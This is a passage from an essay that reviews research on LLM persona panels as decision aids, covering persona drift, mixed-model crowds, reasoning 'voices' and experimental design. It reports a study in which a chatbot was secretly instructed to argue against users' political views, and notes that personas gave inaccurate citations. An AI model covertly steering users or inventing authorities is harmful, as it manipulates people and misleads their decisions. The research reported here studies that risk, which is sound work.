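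In another experiment, each persona read an argument against its current position, and the researchers varied only the argument's stated source. In every model, fewer personas switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when no source was given. When it was attributed to the persona itself, from its previous turn, 81% to 93% switched. If human players predict conflicts well because they respond to each other, these personas lack what makes the method work.

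### Speakers that differ

Exchange helps when the speakers are different models. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* tested small models from three companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered a question alone. Then one of each joined a simulated chat room and exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds, trying to agree on an answer. The researchers compared the consensus with the average of the three original answers.

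The models did this on four tasks: counting plastic disks in photographs of a jar, judging papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looking for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecasting the 2026 football World Cup. The consensus was more accurate than the average on all four. On the disk counts, the typical error shrank from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5, a useful but modest gain. The models improved less when they saw each other's estimates without discussing them, so discussion added something beyond sharing the estimates. On the World Cup, the groups' combined forecasts beat the combined individual forecasts in 31 of 44 events.

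But groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking, on either the jars or the papers. Averaging works better when errors differ, as the formula for a panel shows, and in these experiments the benefit of conversation also depended on differences within the group.

The best single model also beat the mixed groups on three of the four tasks: Gemini on the jars and the football, and Claude on the papers. But Gemini was the least accurate of the three models at spotting sabotage, so a user who picked it for that task because of its skill with jars would have chosen badly. A mixed group is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best for their question.

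The chief executive's three executives would usually be copies of one model with different instructions, an arrangement the researchers didn't test. The Korean debates suggest that giving copies different personas doesn't make them different enough to learn from each other, although those debates concerned policy preferences, which have no correct answer. For estimating the carbon saved, the evidence better supports a conversation between three companies' models than one between three personas on the same model.

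### Getting a wider range of opinions

A chief executive looking for missed considerations needs a range of ideas more than consensus. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) measured how much of that range comes from personas and how much from interaction. Seven models answered 100 open questions that people had put to a chatbot, on subjects such as AI ethics, religion and economic systems. Some answers were written without a persona, and others with one of 20 personas at four levels of detail, from a single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" to a profile with a life story of about 150 words.

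Yao also tested three formats. A persona could answer once, answer and then respond to two neutral follow-up questions, or join four other personas in a three-round discussion. Another model split the responses into separate opinions. Yao then measured how far apart those opinions were in meaning and how many distinct categories they formed.

The one-sentence occupation produced most of the increase in spread on most models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently help, and on three of the seven models it reduced the spread. Telling a model without a persona to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, and the same was true of listing characteristics such as age, income and politics in its instructions. The best of these simpler alternatives, giving the model a different personality for each answer, increased the spread only about 37% as much as an occupation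 did. It seems to help when different characters give the answers, even if those characters are barely described.

Discussion reduced the benefit of detailed personas. Compared with no persona, the most detailed ones increased the number of distinct categories by 46% when each answered once, by 82% when each also answered the follow-up questions alone, and by only 15% in a discussion. Instructions to disagree or to cover a wider range didn't increase the spread of opinions in discussions, and an instruction to agree reduced it. This fits the Korean debates, where the personas also made most of their changes without hearing from anyone else.

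Yao nevertheless recommends using discussion alongside the other formats because it produces different opinions. On average, 79% of the categories found in either the discussions or the solo follow-ups had no close match in the other format. For comparison, two random halves of one set of answers differed by about 30%. But the 30% figure comes from models without personas. Two runs of the same five personas in the same format might differ by more than 30%, so some of the gap could be chance.

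A wider range of opinions doesn't necessarily include more useful objections. Yao acknowledges that an irrelevant or implausible opinion could increase these scores because it is unlike the others. The personas were also ordinary members of the public answering general questions, with no stake in the outcome. The results are a good reason to give the engineer and the finance director separate turns, but they don't show that what either says will be useful.

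### The voices inside one answer

Many current models reason at length before they answer. If that reasoning already contains several points of view, separate personas may be unnecessary. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that it does contain them, and that this is partly why such models are good at solving problems.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and science to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to models without the same training in reasoning. Another language model then looked for signs of conversation in the output. After adjusting for R1's longer output, R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than a similar model without that training to ask a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch perspective. In R1's work on a chemistry problem, the judging model identified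 five perspectives, including one that sceptically rechecked assumptions and another that recalled similar reactions.

To check the judging model, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of real debates and had the model estimate how many people had spoken. Its estimates correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. However, every debate had between two and eight speakers, so the check doesn't show whether the model would recognise when a single author raises a doubt and then resolves it. The five perspectives on the chemistry problem may therefore be one line of reasoning with repeated corrections.

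Two further experiments suggest that the conversational style contributes to performance. In the first, Kim and colleagues examined a smaller model derived from R1 and found a pattern of internal activity that appears with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results much more often, but Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for less than a quarter of the gain.

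In the second experiment, the researchers trained small models on worked solutions, then rewarded them only for correct answers and formatting. Some models saw solutions written as dialogues, and others saw monologues for the same problems. Early in the reward stage, one model reached about 38% accuracy after training on dialogues and 28% after monologues. For another model, the gap later grew to 40% against 18%. A version of the first model that trained on neither kind of solution eventually caught up, and it developed conversational habits along the way even though they weren't directly rewarded.

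So a single model can benefit from writing several voices, at least on problems with a right answer. But the voices in R1's reasoning all work on the same problem, and none represents a competing interest, such as that of a finance director who would rather spend the money elsewhere. A reasoning model might catch an error in the engineer's projections but overlook the people who live beside the plant, unless the request mentions them.

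### One request for objections

The obvious alternative to a panel is therefore a single request to a reasoning model, such as "List the ten strongest objections to this investment, and say who would raise each one." No published experiment seems to compare this with separate personas. The closest is Yao's study, in which an instruction to consider diverse perspectives barely worked, but that instruction included no request for a list and no named stakeholders.

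There are reasons to expect either method to work better. A model writing a list has its earlier objections in context and can avoid repeating them. Separate personas can't, so the engineer and the maintenance manager may both spend their turns on corrosion. But a model that writes every objection in one response may settle on one idea of what matters and attribute different parts of it to different people. A list is also much shorter, which helps the reader but makes the two methods hard to compare. A fair test would have to give the list as many words as the panel, or count only the panel's ten best points.

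Until someone runs that test, the list is a sensible place to start because it takes so little effort. The chief executive can then ask for separate statements and see whether they add anything. Yao's results suggest keeping persona descriptions short, running each persona separately, and following up with a neutral question that asks for further opinions. This is synthetic deliberation with α = 0, where no voice is given the others' statements. The evidence supports it as a way to widen the range of opinions, but not yet as a way to improve decisions.

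The evidence that an exchange between personas on one model adds anything is much weaker. If a persona changes position in the transcript, that could be drift, and if it keeps its position, that could be an effect of the prompt, so the chief executive should ignore which persona seems to have won.

An exchange might still be useful for seeing how the arguments fit together. Separate statements might not show, for example, which of the three executives a successful pilot plant would persuade. The chief executive could show each persona the proposed pilot and ask what it would change. The personas would need to give relevant replies, not change their minds, but none of these experiments measured how well personas give relevant replies.

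## What happens when a person chooses the voices, reads them and decides

Even if the personas give relevant replies, the chief executive still has to choose which personas to ask for, read what they write and decide about the investment. A good transcript helps little if it leaves out the persona that mattered, or if the chief executive skims it, believes all of it or ignores it.

### Who gets a seat

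The person who chooses which voices the model presents can leave out whoever has the most important objection. This is equally true of imagined deliberation, because nobody can imagine the views of someone they have forgotten, such as a maintenance manager.

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, tested what happens when the cast changes. Zohny built a system called ADEPT, in which personas debate a policy as if they sat on a hospital ethics committee. In the test case, an English health system expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours and has only 32 ventilators. The committee had to recommend one of four rules, all of which rank patients by their chance of survival:

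- Reassess: check patients every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if its user gets much worse.
- Lottery: if patients tie for the last ventilator, draw lots, with an extra ticket for people from deprived areas and front-line health workers.
- Allocate once: never take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.
- Essential workers: reassess as above, but give essential workers extra points.

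OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, played all six personas. Each made an opening statement, answered the others and voted in secret. Zohny then replaced two of the personas and ran the debate again.

| Persona | Vote in the first debate | Vote in the second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess | Lottery |
| Consequentialist (judges by results) | Reassess | Lottery |
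| Virtue ethicist (judges by good character) | Lottery | Allocate once |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | |
| Care ethicist (stresses relationships) | Lottery | |
| Deontologist (judges by duties) | | Allocate once |
| Legal adviser | | Lottery |

Both committees chose the lottery by four votes to two, but three of the four personas who took part in both debates changed their votes, and the reassessment rule lost all its support. A hospital board that looked only at the result would not see that the votes had changed with the cast.

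The legal adviser also argued that taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another "is not supported by any English authority". If that is correct, two of the four rules may be unlawful, and two personas in the first debate voted for one of them. If it is wrong, the second debate could discourage a board from choosing the rule that saves the most lives. A board would need a real lawyer to check the claim. Zohny warns about this and reports that the care ethicist supported some claims with inaccurate citations.

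The consequentialist's figures are no more reliable. In the first debate, this persona estimated that reassessment would save six to nine more people than rules that never move a ventilator. In the second, it estimated that choosing the lottery would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, or about one person at most among 58 patients. This time it also counted lost public trust, lawsuits and staff trauma, without explaining where the numbers came from.

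Zohny ran each cast only once, so chance could account for some of the changed votes. If each persona had an even chance of voting differently when the same cast debated again, three or more of the four would change their votes in 31% of reruns. With a one-in-four chance, this would happen in 5% of reruns. Repeating each debate twenty times would show how stable the votes are. Even then, a changed vote wouldn't prove that one persona had persuaded another, since personas in sealed monologues change sides too.

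Neither cast included a patient, a relative or an essential worker from outside the hospital, and nobody voted for the rule that favours essential workers. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post, Zohny points out that some injustices may never come up if nobody invites, for example, an indigenous health advocate. Zohny also suggests that a future version could detect when a debate neglects a kind of concern and propose a persona to raise it. The chief executive can do something similar now by asking a model, before naming anyone, who the investment would affect. The model could miss the same people, so it is also worth asking the real engineer who else to consult.

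How the decision-maker describes a persona can matter as much as whether to include it. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked simulated clients of a business-services firm to consider two revisions of its contract. One changed only the liability terms, and the other also changed the payment terms. When the model had detailed descriptions of the clients, acceptance was 17 percentage points higher for the broader revision. Without those descriptions, it was nearly 16 points lower, so the firm would have reached the opposite conclusion. The two versions of the prompt differed in other ways too, so the descriptions may not explain the whole reversal.

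A language model also makes it easy to try again. Suppose a chief executive who favours the investment has a 30% chance of getting a supportive transcript on each attempt. After five attempts, the chance of having at least one is 83%. People can rig an imagined debate too, but it doesn't give them a document to show the board. Writing down the cast, the instructions and the number of runs beforehand would make it harder to pick out a favourable transcript, as long as the chief executive keeps every transcript.

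### Watching other people argue

Park and colleagues think that reading a deliberation may have an advantage over taking part in one, because the speakers keep the perspectives distinct and leave the reader free to combine them. In the January 2025 version of their paper, they write that observers of dialogue showed "superior integration abilities". Their main support is a study of how students learn from videos.

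Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017), in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, analysed an earlier experiment in which students learned about diffusion, the process by which dye spreads through water. Ten students had individual lessons on camera. Another 40 watched videos in pairs. Half the pairs watched one of those lessons, and half watched the same tutors lecture on the same material. Every pair answered 22 questions in a workbook. Students who had watched a lesson improved significantly on the test questions that required deeper understanding, while those who had watched a lecture did not.

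Students who watched a lesson learned about as much as the students who took part in it, so the result doesn't show that observers do better than participants. The experiment also didn't measure how well anyone kept two perspectives apart or combined them.

Chi and colleagues looked for the cause in the videos but found no relationship between how much viewers learned and how many searching questions the tutor asked, how much feedback the tutor gave or how many mistakes the student on camera made. With only ten pairs watching the lessons, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The lesson viewers did work harder than the lecture viewers. They made 45 substantive comments each, compared with 28 in the lecture group. They also worked out 16.7 of the 22 answers themselves and copied the rest from the video, while the lecture group worked out only 10.9. Across all 20 pairs, those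 who commented more also learned more, although abler students may simply do both.

Mistakes seem to have prompted some of this effort. Viewers made 8.4 comments on problems where the student on camera got something wrong and the tutor responded, compared with 5.3 on other problems. Chi and colleagues suggest that watching someone struggle makes viewers try harder.

A discussion among three executives voiced by a model is very different from a tutoring session. Diffusion has a correct explanation, which the tutor knows and the student is trying to learn. When the finance director and the sustainability director disagree about what the firm owes to society, neither knows a correct answer in the way the tutor does. The engineer's doubts are closer to the tutoring case because tests could show whether the equipment works, but none of the personas has the test results. The model's executives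 are also likely to sound fluent and confident, so the reader may see little of the struggling that apparently helped in the tutoring sessions.

Two later studies tested the videos in real courses. Qian, Hong and Chi (2024), in *Learning from watching dialog and monolog videos in online STEM courses*, assigned 416 biology students to watch lessons or lectures, either alone or in pairs. Students who watched lessons scored 69.1% on the final test, compared with 65.7% for those who watched lectures. The gap was the same size for students who watched alone, as a chief executive would read a transcript. In a mathematics course with 74 students, all watching alone, the lesson group scored 57.8% and the lecture group 46.2%. The lessons were longer than the lectures in both courses, so extra time may have helped. But *Failure to replicate using dialogue videos in learning* (2018) reports no significant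 difference in another biology course, and suggests that the choice of students for the videos and viewers' preference for lectures may explain the result.

In both of Qian and colleagues' courses, the instructor told viewers to pause the video and solve similar problems on a worksheet, and over 94% of students handed in their worksheets. The results are therefore weak evidence about someone who reads a transcript without stopping. A chief executive could copy the procedure, and combine imagined with synthetic deliberation, by covering the engineer's reply, writing down what the engineer would probably say, and then reading on.

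### Reasons you think of and reasons you are given

Chi and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment in which tutors could use only general prompts, such as "What were you thinking there?", and weren't allowed to explain anything or give feedback. The students learned as much as those who had ordinary tutoring. If the same is true of decisions, a model that asks the chief executive what the engineer would object to could be as useful as one that writes the objection, provided the chief executive knows enough to answer.

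Thinking of your own reasons can also make you more stubborn. Park and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who explained why two things might be connected became more confident that they were. A chief executive who spends an evening explaining why the investment should succeed may become surer of it without learning anything new. Park and colleagues also cite a 1984 experiment in which asking people to consider the opposite possibility reduced this kind of bias. So it matters which reasons people produce, as well as who produces them.

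*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, used a language model to draw out people's own thoughts. The 128 participants, all in the middle of a major life decision, first wrote down everything they could think of, then answered at least ten questions from one of two versions of a chatbot. One version recorded whether their thoughts concerned feelings and values, outside circumstances or past experience, and asked about whichever of these they had neglected. The other had the same aims and underlying model but kept no such record.

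People who used the first version combined more kinds of thinking in their writing and felt better supported. Those who used the second wrote more like one another, mostly in analytical language. So a model can make people's reasoning more alike even when it only asks questions and offers no opinions. The study didn't follow anyone through to a decision, so we don't know whether the broader reflection led to better decisions.

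Reading a transcript takes less effort than answering questions, and people can be tempted to hand the rest of the work to the model too. In a small trial of a persona tool called StanceLab, one participant pasted the model's points into a draft and rewrote them, then realised that the model could do the rewriting as well. A chief executive could likewise ask the model which of the three executives was right, and so avoid integrating their views, which Park and colleagues want to leave to the person.

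### Believing too much or too little

A decision-maker can go wrong by accepting a persona's bad argument, which is over-reliance, or by rejecting a good one, which is dismissal. Judging a decision-maker requires knowing how often they make each error. Someone who accepts 80% of the good arguments in a transcript and 75% of the bad ones barely distinguishes between them.

The StanceLab trial shows how hard it is to tell which kind of reader a user is from their satisfaction. In *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six people from a student developer community prepare their opinions on two issues before sharing them. The participants used an ordinary chatbot for one issue. For the other, each message got a question from an interviewer, a suggestion from a mentor and a challenge from an opponent.

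At least three of the six users said a persona had helped by exposing a gap in their thinking. One had been discussing whether the community was too large when a persona asked whether size was really the problem. The opponent was the riskiest of the three personas because it sometimes attacked a point the user had already abandoned.

Three participants also found it hard to manage several replies at once. One said, "I normally cannot suddenly handle that many things at once," and estimated that answering a single persona took 70% to 80% of their attention. Written voices may reduce how much the decision-maker has to remember, as Park and colleagues expect, but the reader still has to attend to each one. Several participants wanted the tool to combine the replies before they had to respond. That would save effort, but the model would then select which objections to pass on.

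Participants rated their confidence in their opinion before and after nine of the 12 sessions. It rose in seven and stayed the same in two, with an average increase of 16.8 points out of 100. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that people left with clearer opinions. It could also be a bad sign, because people who have just met serious objections should sometimes become less sure. The trial didn't assess whether the opinions had improved, so it can't show which interpretation is right. It also can't show whether the personas did better than the ordinary chatbot, because each person used the two for different issues.

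If the chief executive reads the sustainability director's case and gives it no weight, it can be hard to tell whether that is a blind spot or a considered judgment. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) put this question to 62 people facing major life decisions, who talked to a later version of the Reflecti-Mate chatbot. Whenever the chatbot was about to steer them towards a neglected kind of consideration, it stopped, described the imbalance and asked why it was there. It did this 232 times.

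The most common answer, at 28%, was that the person had deliberately prioritised some things. In another 11% of answers, people said the nature of the decision required it, as when someone needs a job to pay the bills. But in 20% they described a personal tendency, such as rationalising negative feelings to avoid facing them, and in 14% they named an emotion or a need. In 7%, they couldn't say why. People often explained the same imbalance differently, so software can't determine from the pattern alone whether someone needs prompting.

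People don't always know their own reasons, and they may say "I chose to focus on this" because it sounds better than admitting they missed something. A single researcher also sorted the answers into categories, and language models given the same task agreed with that sorting only moderately. Still, the study gives the chief executive a useful question to ask before setting aside a persona's argument, namely why it doesn't count. A colleague can check an answer such as "the law already covers it".

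Some readers dismiss an argument because of who makes it, as seniors often did in Lee and colleagues' experiment when an AI system posted an objection. In Chiang and colleagues' 2024 experiment, however, a language model playing devil's advocate made groups more accurate. Those groups may have been more willing to listen because it was criticising another machine.

Companies have started to use personas for real decisions. Zhu and colleagues ran simulations for twelve industry partners, on questions such as how to price a subscription and why people hesitate to sign up for a website. For a professional networking site, about 98% of the personas reached the sign-up page, but only about 1% said they would register. Their explanations mentioned identity checks and what would happen to their documents, which suggested that making the site easier to navigate wouldn't help. In the subscription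 study, 98% of personas said a cheap introductory offer was a good deal and 51% said they would subscribe.

A firm could sensibly read the personas' complaints about recurring payments and then test different renewal terms on customers, but it would be relying on the personas far too much if it budgeted for half of its visitors to subscribe. Zhu and colleagues recommend such tests and describe their results as hypotheses to test on people. They don't report whether any partner made a better decision as a result, so the twelve cases show little more than that firms find the method useful enough to try.

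### Who is steering

A panel of personas could also lead the chief executive towards a conclusion that somebody else prefers. The best evidence on how far a chatbot can do this in ordinary use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for eight weeks. For some voters, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

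The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted 1% of people and the open conversation shifted 21%.

The small effect is reassuring for people who use a chatbot to plan trips or write emails, but less so for the chief executive. Covert persuasion failed largely because basic income seldom came up. In the covert group, 40% never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Someone who asks for a deliberation about a green-technology investment has raised the subject themselves and intends to read several pages about it.

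Another experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to give either a favourable or a balanced account of it. People who got the favourable account moved towards it by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later a difference of 0.101 remained. That is less than half the effect of the openly persuasive conversation, but about five times that of the covert campaign.

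A panel should be less one-sided than either, because some of the personas argue against the others. It could still lean if one side gets weaker arguments or if the personas drift towards the same conclusion, as many did in the Korean debates. The reader may be slower to notice the lean because they asked for all sides and seem to have received them. It can happen without anyone intending it, although a firm that sells such panels could do it deliberately.

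Training might offer some protection. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short exercise in which people play the part of a language model going through its training. Afterwards, their odds of being persuaded by an AI agent were 42% lower than a control group's. If half of the control group were persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would be. The result only just reached statistical significance. A chief executive also needs to be open to good arguments, so a lower rate of persuasion is an improvement only if it comes mostly from resisting bad ones.

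### A direct test

The obvious experiment would randomly assign people to imagine the perspectives themselves or to read a model's personas, and then score their decisions. No one seems to have published such an experiment, though several studies come close.

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) compared people who met AI-generated versions of their future selves with people who had only their own imagination. It recorded whether they changed their choice and how confident and conflicted they felt, but not whether they chose well. *A Day in Their Shoes* (2025) had people play through model-written stories about workers in stigmatised jobs, and measured stigma. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) put 217 students into groups with a supportive AI teammate, a sceptical one or none, so the students took part in a discussion rather than reading one.

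In *Agora* (2026), 44 students wrote policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. Only half could see and hear simulated citizens' reasons for supporting or opposing a draft. This comes close to testing whether reading personas improves a decision. But the students' aim was to win as much support as possible from those same simulated citizens, so they could do well by learning what drew support from the model. With 22 students in each group, the study would also probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations, which is very large.

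A proper test needs six groups, because "reading personas" combines several things, any of which might help. Every group would get the same briefing and the same amount of time.

| Group | What people do before deciding | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Think and take notes | Nothing, for comparison |
| Guided imagining | Write what each stakeholder would say and how the others would answer | A prompt to consider every stakeholder |
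| Plain list | Read a model's list of the main objections | The model's knowledge |
| Separate personas | Read a statement from each persona, written independently | Distinct voices |
| Interacting personas | Read an exchange between the same personas | Replies |
| Real stakeholders | Question the people concerned | What only those people know |

Comparing guided imagining with separate personas would test Park and colleagues' central claim. If the plain list did as well as the personas, the benefit would come from the model's knowledge, and the personas would be unnecessary.

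The number of people depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where n is the number in each group and d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. If d is 0.3, n is about 175, so six groups need 1,050 people. A difference of 0.3 is modest: if you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the better group would have the better score about 58% of the time.

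That number covers a single comparison chosen in advance. Comparing each of the other five groups with the unaided one, and correcting for the added risk of false positives, raises it to about 260 per group. Giving everyone a similar decision to make beforehand would lower it. If scores on the two decisions had a correlation of 0.5, 131 people per group would be enough for a single comparison. Some differences would still be too small to detect in practice. If letting the personas reply to one another improved decisions by only 0.1 standard deviations, detecting the improvement would take about 1,570 people in each of those two groups.

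Scoring the decisions is harder than recruiting participants. The researchers could use real cases with known outcomes, disguised the way Green disguised the Euphrates dispute and recent enough that the model hasn't read about them. They would need many cases, since a method that helps on hard questions can do harm on easy ones. Each participant should also get a newly generated transcript, because if all 175 read the same one, the experiment would test that transcript rather than the method.

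To measure over-reliance and dismissal, researchers could plant one false objection in some transcripts and one decisive, true objection in others, then check which ones people acted on. For the many decisions that have no correct answer, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) suggests another approach. Its 240 participants ranked investments in a task with several defensible answers, while an AI argued for one of six possible rankings. If researchers choose the recommended ranking at random, any overall shift towards it shows how much people follow the AI regardless of what it recommends. For the moral part of a decision, real engineers and maintenance workers could read the participants' written reasons and judge whether these address the objections that people in those jobs would raise.

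The group that questions real people would take the most work, because 175 participants speaking to three stakeholders each would mean 525 conversations for a single case. But asking made a large difference when couples predicted each other's answers, so this group could probably be smaller. With 60 people and 180 conversations, the study could still detect a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations between this group and any of the full-sized groups.
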